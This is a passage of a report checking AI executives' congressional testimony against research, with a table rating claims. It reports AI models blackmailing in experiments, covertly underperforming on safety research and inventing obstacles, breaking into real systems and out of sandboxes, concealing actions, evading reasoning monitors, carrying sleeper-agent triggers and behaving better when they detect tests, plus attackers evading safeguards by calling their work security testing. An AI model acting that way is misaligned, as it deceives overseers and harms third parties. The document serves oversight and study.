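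Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (May 2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 datasets, and asked several models how likely each transcript was to come from a test. A model's score was the probability that it gave a random test transcript a higher estimate than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts in which an AI carried out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

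Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result does not show that a model would check unprompted whether it was being tested, or behave differently if it did. But the result was public a month before Clark testified, and gave developers a reason to doubt that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it.

Testers can fail to draw out an ability that a model has, which is known as the elicitation problem. A model that recognises a test could also make this problem worse by deliberately doing badly.

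Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether a remedy has worked. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at the independent evaluator Apollo Research and at OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about principles forbidding covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

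That is about a thirtyfold reduction, in situations the training had not covered. However, the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this reasoning made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they reasoned that they might be in a test.

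### Clark's answer to Dunn

Representative Neal Dunn told Clark that he found the blackmail experiment disturbing, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark replied that Dunn shouldn't be worried, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If such behaviour appeared in American models, he said, "You will know about it". He said the severe risk was that it might appear in Chinese models without anybody in the United States finding out.

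This reassurance is **overstated**. The evidence showed only that American companies had found and published some dangerous behaviour. Whether Congress would hear about the rest depended on tests detecting it and on companies choosing to publish the results. Anthropic had just reported in its own study that its model behaved much better when it believed it was in a test.

Clark told Representative Ro Khanna that the companies' voluntary agreements with the government covered weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of cyberattack. In his prepared statement, he asked Congress to pay for federal tests of "further afield risks like the blackmail example". So the government partnership he described to Dunn did not yet seem to cover the danger Dunn had asked about. Clark also told Khanna that it was too early to decide whether to require outside verification, because the country first had to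 design tests that everyone agreed on.

His claim that "we can manage it at home" is **overstated** for the same reasons. He was talking about the kind of risk powerful AI would pose, and he named no method that would control it. Anthropic's system card had been more limited, saying the company did not think Claude Opus 4's worrying behaviour amounted to a major new risk, partly because the model lacked consistent harmful tendencies and was poor at acting by itself on any that arose.

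Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that Anthropic had shown that a developer could build a "sleeper agent", a model that seems fine until a certain word or phrase triggers different behaviour. He said it was "very hard" to find out whether a model was one, and estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a model brought in from outside.

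Clark's statement that sleeper agents are hard to find is **supported**. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the largest models. Training them on prompts that had drawn out the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Nobody outside the company can check the one-month estimate.

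At the hearing, Clark applied this finding only to Chinese models, but Hubinger and colleagues had got their results with Anthropic's own models. In the addendum to his statement, Clark wrote more broadly that some risks are hard to test for and that this "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". He described the problem accurately, but a legislator could instead conclude that if outsiders cannot test for a danger, they also cannot check whether a developer deserves that trust.

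### How much access an auditor needs

Clark could have made a better argument for treating American and Chinese models differently. A company knows how it trained its own model, which makes faults much easier to find.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had demonstrated this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the programs that predict human ratings during RLHF. They invented 52 such mistakes, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model on documents that described them. The model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong, but did not reveal its objective when asked.

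Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal numbers and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not identify it.

The result is one of the best reasons for optimism from 2025, because trained investigators found a hidden aim that the model would not reveal. But they examined only one model, its flaw was planted, and its training data included documents describing that flaw. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The fourth team's failure matters for Clark's proposal to expand government testing. Federal testers who can only question a model are in a similar position to that team, so Congress would need to decide how much access to give them.

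### Looking inside the model

Investigators with access to a model's internal numbers can also try to catch dangerous behaviour as it happens. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that they could predict almost perfectly when one of the company's sleeper agents was about to misbehave, using a simple measurement of its internal activity. The measurement works only once the trigger is present, so people could use it to detect misbehaviour while the model is in use, but not to find an unknown trigger in advance. The researchers also warned that it might not work on a model that had become deceptive naturally.

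Interpretability had advanced a lot since Amodei's first testimony. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced some of the steps by which a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. They found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

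In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts inside one of its medium-sized models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. He hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to use interpretability to detect most problems reliably.

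Clark did not mention any of this in June. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, raised the point, telling the committee that AI systems are "grown" rather than built and that "we can't really break them open". Clark's facts and the cautious addendum to his statement closely matched Anthropic's publications, but his reassurances went further than the research did.

Researchers have since used interpretability to study evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests, and when they suppressed these patterns, the model behaved worse in some cases. Developers can use this technique to estimate how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, although they cannot be sure they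 have suppressed all the relevant activity.

### Refusals of biological weapons questions

Clark's claim that testing and controls can mitigate misuse is easier to assess because he gave figures. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and to two Claude 4 models. The DeepSeek model refused to answer four, and the Claude models refused 13 and 12.

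After the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens wrote that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. The Claude models refused about three times as often as DeepSeek's, but they answered roughly half of the questions. Clark's written answers, submitted in September, repeated the figures without pointing out that they contradict her claim.

Clark's claim is **supported**, because mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and his original statement included the figures. Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 4 with separate filters meant to block help with biological weapons, and a refusal rate might not reflect their effect. But Clark described 50% as the "expected" refusal threshold for questions that experts considered concerning, and did not explain why half would be enough.

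### Graham and the spying campaign

Graham's claims were about people misusing Claude rather than the model's own behaviour. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. One of Anthropic's automatic systems detected suspicious activity, which triggered a human investigation. The company found the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and then banned the accounts.

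Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken two weeks. Graham said the attackers had hidden where they were connecting from, split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and convinced Claude that it was carrying out legitimate security tests. Magaziner replied that a request to look for weaknesses should itself raise an alarm. Graham had acknowledged that defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, and that this was one of the key difficulties in cybersecurity.

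Graham's account of the detection is **supported** by the report Anthropic had published in November, though outsiders have to rely on the company for the dates. He was open about how the attackers had evaded Anthropic's safeguards. He also argued that Anthropic could detect the group because the group had to use an American model. That was true in this case, but one detection is not enough to estimate what share of such campaigns the company catches. Representative Morgan Luttrell raised a similar worry when he asked whether the attackers might be watching how Anthropic fixed the problem. Graham agreed that sophisticated groups were preparing for the next opportunity.

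Graham did not mention blackmail or models that recognise tests. The omission was minor at a hearing on cybersecurity, and no member asked about either subject. Seven weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had published its first full assessment of whether its models might cause a disaster by acting against the company's wishes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

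### The case that detection has improved

By late 2026, developers were looking for dangerous behaviour on a much larger scale, and outsiders were checking more of their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Clark had told Dunn that companies would do this research and publish it, and they have mostly continued to do both.

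Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, found in a search of the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

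Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million, more than any team of people could have read. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Some behaviour has also improved by the developers' own measures. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for public use, did so 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

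Companies have also continued to publish unflattering results. In *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as research into AI capabilities. The earlier Sol model had shown almost no gap.

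### The case that detection still falls short

The same discoveries also show how much the companies' routine checks had missed. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect Astra's underperformance. A weak result can look the same whether a model is unable or unwilling to do better, so OpenAI measured the underperformance by comparing matched tasks. The underperformance had grown during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could not find the exact cause, but it did find an association with the model's ethical doubts. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right.

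Anthropic's first scan had similar limits. It missed one of the four incidents, from January 2026, because the company did not realise that those transcripts came from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the incident only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. In these incidents, Claude broke into real systems after being told that nothing was real. This complicates the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test. The Chinese attackers had exploited a similar weakness by telling Claude that its work was a security test.

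Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Astra said much more often than Sol that it was being tested, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning, so it may have recognised tests more often than its remarks show. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests less informative.

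The reasoning a model writes before it answers is one of the main things OpenAI monitors. OpenAI found that Astra could evade this monitoring when instructed to. It had no evidence that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But it wrote that the results showed the importance of developing ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, said that such monitoring "has no good substitute now". Interpretability had therefore not yet become the reliable detector that Amodei hoped for by 2027.

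Outside reviewers also had doubts about Anthropic's methods. In August 2026, the company judged that its models' misbehaviour in high-stakes settings posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities.

That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there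 was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither. METR had been less critical in March, when it reviewed an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places that needed more analysis.

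A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker as models improve. In November 2026, METR published a second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. With much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

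## Which overstatements legislators challenged and which they did not

No member of Congress questioned any of the nine overstated claims, or either of the two contradicted ones, at the hearings or in the published written questions. Members questioned nine of the other 30 claims, at least in part.

| Verdict | Witness and date | Claim | Held up later? | Did a member question it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
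| Overstated | Altman, May 2023 | GPT-4 refuses disallowed requests more than 99% of the time | No | No |
| Overstated | Altman, May 2023 | Independent audits precede any new system | Unclear | Not until 2024 |
| Overstated | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI has robust safety and monitoring systems | Unclear | Not until 2024 |
| Overstated | Montgomery, May 2023 | AI systems "are within our control today" | No | No |
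| Overstated | Amodei, July 2023 | Anthropic's measures "ensure" that nobody misuses its model for biological weapons | Unclear | No |
| Overstated | Smith, Sept 2023 | Safety brakes would keep AI under human control "at all times" | Unclear | No |
| Overstated | Altman, May 2025 | OpenAI red-teams "relentlessly" | Unclear | No |
| Overstated | Clark, June 2025 | If American models behave dangerously, "You will know about it" | Partly | No |
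| Overstated | Clark, June 2025 | The United States can manage such risks at home | Unclear | No |
| Contradicted | Altman, May 2023 | GPT-4 "ended training in 2021" | No | No |
| Contradicted | Amodei, July 2023 | Anthropic does not train on public information | No | No |
| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2023 | GPT-4 is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests | Unclear | No |
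| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2023 | RLHF is another way of giving a model values | Partly | No |
| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI spent over six months testing GPT-4 | Yes | No |
| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2023 | A model must meet "a bar of safety" | Partly | Yes, Kennedy in writing |
| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI has used a self-replication test | Yes | Yes, Kennedy in writing |
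| True but incomplete | Amodei, July 2023 | Anthropic looks inside AI systems to see why they make decisions | Partly | No |
| True but incomplete | Smith, May 2025 | Separate boards review Copilot before release | Unclear | No |
| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2025 | Outside testers are a critical part of the process | Yes | No |
| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2025 | False statements are becoming much rarer | Unclear | Yes, Markey in writing |
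| True but incomplete | Altman, May 2025 | Emotional reliance on AI needs careful watching | Yes | No |
| True but incomplete | Clark, June 2025 | Claude threatened blackmail "in some scenarios" | Yes | Partly, Krishnamoorthi |
| Cannot be checked | Altman, May 2023 | GPT-4 refuses more harmful requests than similar models | Unclear | Partly, Hirono |
| Cannot be checked | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI has tested for self-exfiltration | Unclear | Yes, Kennedy in writing |
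| Cannot be checked | Altman, June 2023 | A safety board reviews the most novel models | Partly | Not until 2024 |
| Cannot be checked | Amodei, July 2023 | Claude has become better at following its principles | Unclear | No |
| Cannot be checked | Smith, Sept 2023 | Bing will not repeat its advice to a reporter | Unclear | Partly, Hawley |
| Cannot be checked | Altman, May 2025 | OpenAI leads the industry in transparency | Unclear | No |
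| Cannot be checked | Clark, June 2025 | Checking a model for hidden behaviour would take a month | Unclear | No |
| Supported | Altman, May 2023 | People have a great deal of control over how they use GPT-4 | Yes | No |
| Supported | Altman, May 2023 | Policymakers need tools for setting a model's values | Yes | No |
| Supported | Amodei, July 2023 | Anthropic's methods are "far from perfect" | Yes | No |
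| Supported | Amodei, July 2023 | Constitutional AI reduces human moderation work | Yes | No |
| Supported | Amodei, July 2023 | Claude may not follow its principles | Yes | Partly, Hawley |
| Supported | Amodei, July 2023 | Tests can seem reliable and later prove not to be | Yes | No |
| Supported | Amodei, July 2023 | Interpretability should help someday | Partly | No |
| Supported | Smith, 2025, in writing | Experts lack agreed ways to evaluate risks | Yes | No |
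| Supported | Clark, June 2025 | Rival companies' models also attempted blackmail | Yes | No |
| Supported | Clark, June 2025 | Hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour is very hard to find | Yes | No |
| Supported | Clark, June 2025 | Testing and controls can reduce misuse | Yes | No |
| Supported | Graham, Dec 2025 | Anthropic caught a spying campaign within two weeks | Yes | Yes, Magaziner |

Asking the question that prompted a claim does not count as challenging it. "Partly" in the last column means a member asked about something closely related. "Unclear" means later evidence does not settle the matter.

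### How the claims went beyond the evidence

Altman cited figures of 99% and 82% without giving the test conditions. Clark supplied them for his figures on biological weapons simply by stating the number of questions and how many each model refused. Even with those details, Representative Stevens later overstated Claude's refusals.

Other claims presented effort as if it were a result. Altman cited six months of work and relentless red teaming, and Montgomery described IBM's ethics board. Effort is some evidence of safety, because a company that does not look for faults will find few. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, told senators in 2024 that companies benefit from having safety teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that they usually leave those teams out of critical decisions.

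The executives' spoken testimony was sometimes less careful than their written statements and sometimes more, so a reader needs both. Altman wrote "feedback" but made the stronger claim of "independent audits" aloud. Amodei wrote "ensure" but said only that Anthropic had "instituted mitigations". Altman told Senator Ossoff that people get around ChatGPT's age limits "all the time", but his written answer to Durbin a month later described the age screening and the parental consent rule without repeating that admission.

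Listeners could also mistake a hope for a present ability, as with Amodei's answer to Klobuchar about looking inside AI systems. Clark's "You will know about it" could be misread the same way, because it depended on tests that did not yet exist for some dangers. Members would have found these statements hard to challenge because each contained some truth, so the useful follow-up is to ask what the company can do today.

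### The careful statements

Amodei made five of the twelve supported statements. The most useful was his warning that training Claude on a principle did not mean it would follow that principle. He was also more cautious than he needed to be in not claiming an advantage over other companies' models. Two days later, researchers reported that Claude 2 had resisted their new attack far better than its rivals.

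Altman was also candid when he told Kennedy in writing that OpenAI only sometimes set fixed targets. Smith told Cantwell that the science of testing was immature. Clark raised the blackmail experiment before anyone asked about it, and Graham explained how attackers had got past Anthropic's safeguards. Members followed up on these admissions little more than they did on the overstatements.

### What senators asked in May 2023

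The senators' questions ranged widely. Marsha Blackburn, who had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, wanted to know how OpenAI would pay artists. Graham asked whether a drone could choose its own target, and Ossoff asked about police who might seek a warrant based on an AI's prediction of someone's behaviour. Peter Welch, speaking at the end of the first round, said, "All the questions I have have been asked, really".

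Nobody asked how GPT-4 behaved when users tried to get around its training. The word "jailbreaks" occurs once in the spoken part of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, where Blumenthal mentioned it in passing while asking Marcus how soon self-aware AI might arrive. Marcus replied that he had no idea.

When Hawley asked about a pause, Altman cited the six months of testing, but Hawley did not ask what OpenAI had done in that time. He did challenge Altman's vague statement that OpenAI might one day need to pause but that "we don't see that yet". Hawley asked, "You don't see what yet?", and Altman replied more specifically that OpenAI had found nothing worrying enough to stop it training its next model. Hawley then asked Montgomery about the pause and moved on to the right to sue, without asking Altman what OpenAI had looked for.

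Altman answered ten numbered questions in writing. Thom Tillis asked three about copyright, and Blumenthal asked one about paying people whose work trains AI. Durbin asked about children, guardrails and liability. Kennedy asked what Congress should consider when writing a law, then made two requests for lists of tests. Those requests drew out OpenAI's fullest account of how it decides to release a model. Kennedy needed no technical knowledge to make them, because Altman had offered him a list at the hearing.

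### Corrections from Marcus

Marcus made most of the corrections in May 2023, warning that nobody could guarantee the systems were safe. After Hirono asked Altman what counted as a harmful request, Marcus told her that researchers could not yet make an AI grasp harm "in the full breadth of its meaning". His point also applies to the 99% figure, because a refusal test covers only the kinds of harm its designers thought to include.

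Marcus also told Blumenthal that a test score means less when the test material resembles the model's training data, and that outsiders did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. He was talking about accuracy, but the same is true of refusal tests.

Marcus once prompted Altman to give the senators a different answer. Blumenthal had asked Altman for his "biggest nightmare" and suggested that it might be the loss of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

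Near the end of the hearing, Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity, which he said was more apparent sitting next to him than on television. He also corrected Hawley, who had described the open letter as a call to halt all AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, explained that it applied only to systems more advanced than GPT-4.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, the same subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside AI companies or sat on their boards. Blumenthal recalled Altman privately assuring him that there would be red teams and "all kinds of guardrails". Hawley said that executives had made the subcommittee many promises and that "today we start to test those promises".

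According to a transcript by Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press (2024), Hawley challenged Altman's 2023 sentence about extensive testing, independent audits and robust monitoring by reading it to Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, and asking her, "In your experience, is that accurate?"

Toner replied that this could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but "The question is how much is enough?" She said it also mattered who made the decisions and what incentives they had. A safety team, she said, might help plan a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before launch and have to do what it could. She added that she was describing the industry in general, not particular incidents at OpenAI.

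Her "yes" is the best evidence for Altman's claim about the audits, because she was one of the directors who had dismissed him and had little reason to flatter him. But Hawley had read out several claims at once, and her answer does not identify an auditor or a report. She also asked Congress to support "a rigorous third party audit ecosystem", which suggests that such audits were not yet routine. The claim is therefore still overstated. If Hawley had asked about the audits alone, she would have had to confirm or deny that they took place, as far as her duty of confidentiality allowed.

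William Saunders, who had spent three years on safety research at OpenAI, testified that the company often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In his 2023 statement, Altman had cited security audits as one of OpenAI's protections. If Saunders was right, either the auditors had missed serious weaknesses or OpenAI had been slow to fix them.

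Saunders also told Blumenthal that people could jailbreak every existing AI system, despite the companies' efforts to prevent it. No senator asked how this fitted with Altman's 99% figure. In his written testimony, Saunders (2024) called for a law requiring that outsiders test models before and after release and share the results.

No one from OpenAI testified at the hearing to dispute these accounts. Both witnesses had left the company in disagreement with its leaders, and Saunders offered no documents in his spoken testimony that outsiders could use to check his claims about security.

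### Letters to OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

Some members had already asked more precise questions in letters. On 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four colleagues sent Altman twelve questions, including whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release and whether it would give government agencies early access to its next major model. They also asked how large a pattern of misuse had to become before OpenAI's monitoring was "highly likely" to catch it. This was the right question to ask about Altman's claim of robust monitoring, but it came fourteen months after he made the claim.

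The senators also asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, and cited a Fortune report that it had never done so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would keep the promise over multiple years, the broadcaster NDTV reported. A multi-year promise is difficult to check, because the company could devote far less than 20% in any one year and still say it was on course.

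On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman about agreements that could stop employees from reporting problems, and cited the Washington Post's account of hurried GPT-4o tests. A week later, Warren and Trahan asked for a detailed account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release, and whether the government's AI Safety Institute would have the power to delay one. These questions were better than most of those at the hearings, because answering them required records and details of specific powers. But individual members cannot compel an answer, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena.

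Altman continued to lobby Congress in June 2026, urging lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department and reject a requirement for approval before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The next month, AI agents broke out of their testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems was responsible. On 29 July, Altman said he was meeting senators to discuss the company's upcoming models (Rozen, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*, 2026).

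Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman in August to ask for the agents' logs. In reply, OpenAI referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Casar called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs. He also said it revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning the company had not properly isolated the agents during the tests.

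Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May 2023 hearing, asked Altman for an explanation on 9 September, after The New York Times reported that the agents had concealed what they were doing (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). As of early December, Altman appeared not to have answered questions about the breach at a public hearing, so his 2026 explanations to Congress were not given under oath.

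### Why members challenged so little

Lack of time, the most obvious explanation, may only partly explain why legislators left some overstatements unchallenged. The rounds in May 2023 lasted seven minutes, which is short, especially when a witness begins with a general answer. But Blumenthal, Hawley and Booker all had a second turn, and written questions aren't limited by hearing time. At a later hearing, Hawley read Altman's claim aloud to Toner in a five-minute round.

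Congress also has few technical specialists. Its Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports on scientific and technical subjects for committees until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has done some similar work since, and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Neither kind of report is designed to check a witness's footnotes in the days before a hearing.

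At the 2024 hearing, Durbin asked how the government could regulate an industry without people who understood it as well as the companies did. Mitchell replied that the congressional staff she had met impressed her, but that technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. Toner thought slow hiring and outdated equipment also kept talented people away.

More specialists would have helped with claims about interpretability or evaluation awareness, but checking the 99% claim only required reading the pages Altman cited, which do not contain the figure. Hawley's office could evidently find technical material, since he began his questions in May 2023 with a research paper on predicting public opinion with language models, published about a month earlier.

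Goodwill probably mattered more. Members tested whether the witnesses agreed with them more than whether their claims were accurate. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and Booker told Altman that he believed in his values. Montgomery, who opposed a new agency, faced the roughest questioning that day. Graham repeatedly interrupted her about her policy, not her claim that AI was under control.

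Legislators were also focused on other subjects. Four of the ten written questions to Altman concerned copyright or payment for training data, and by 2025 the senators were mainly interested in competition with China. These are legitimate subjects, and a member who cares about musicians in Tennessee has good reason to ask about copyright.

Legislators' sharper questions usually followed a public disclosure by a journalist, an insider or a company. Hawley challenged Smith about Bing after a reporter described the chatbot's advice, and Krishnamoorthi pressed Clark about an experiment Anthropic had published. The letters of 2024 and 2026 followed newspaper investigations. None of these questions seems to have come from checking a witness's footnote against its source. A claim was therefore likely to go unchallenged unless someone outside Congress had already found the problem.

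### Whether hearings should verify claims

It may be unfair to judge hearings by how many errors members catch, because hearings are also meant to decide which problems deserve a law, put companies' positions on record and draw public attention. Blumenthal described the May 2023 hearing as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". On that view, it is more useful for a senator to ask whether Congress should require independent testing than to dispute a percentage, since such a law would produce reliable figures for everyone.

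By this measure the hearings achieved something, because Blumenthal and Hawley drew up a framework that included licences and an independent oversight body, and witnesses at a 2024 hearing praised it. But at that hearing, sixteen months after Altman first testified, Blumenthal was still hoping that the text of a bill would be ready "very, very shortly". The accuracy of the companies' own assurances mattered because Congress had to rely heavily on them in the meantime.

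Members do not have to choose between the two purposes. They can discuss policy at the hearing and have staff check the main factual claims afterwards, as Kennedy's written requests showed. Five questions, asked aloud or in writing, would have exposed some of the largest gaps:

1. **Altman's 99% refusal rate:** How many prompts were in the test, who wrote them, and how often did GPT-4 refuse when testers used known jailbreaks?
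2. **Altman's independent audits:** Who audited GPT-4, what standard did they apply, and may the committee read their report?
3. **Altman's six months of testing:** Which tests did OpenAI repeat on the version it released, and what result would have stopped the release?
4. **Amodei's account of looking inside AI systems:** What dangerous behaviour has Anthropic found in Claude this way that it had not already seen in the model's answers?
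5. **Clark's "You will know about it":** If a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, how would Anthropic find out, and what would oblige the company to tell Congress?
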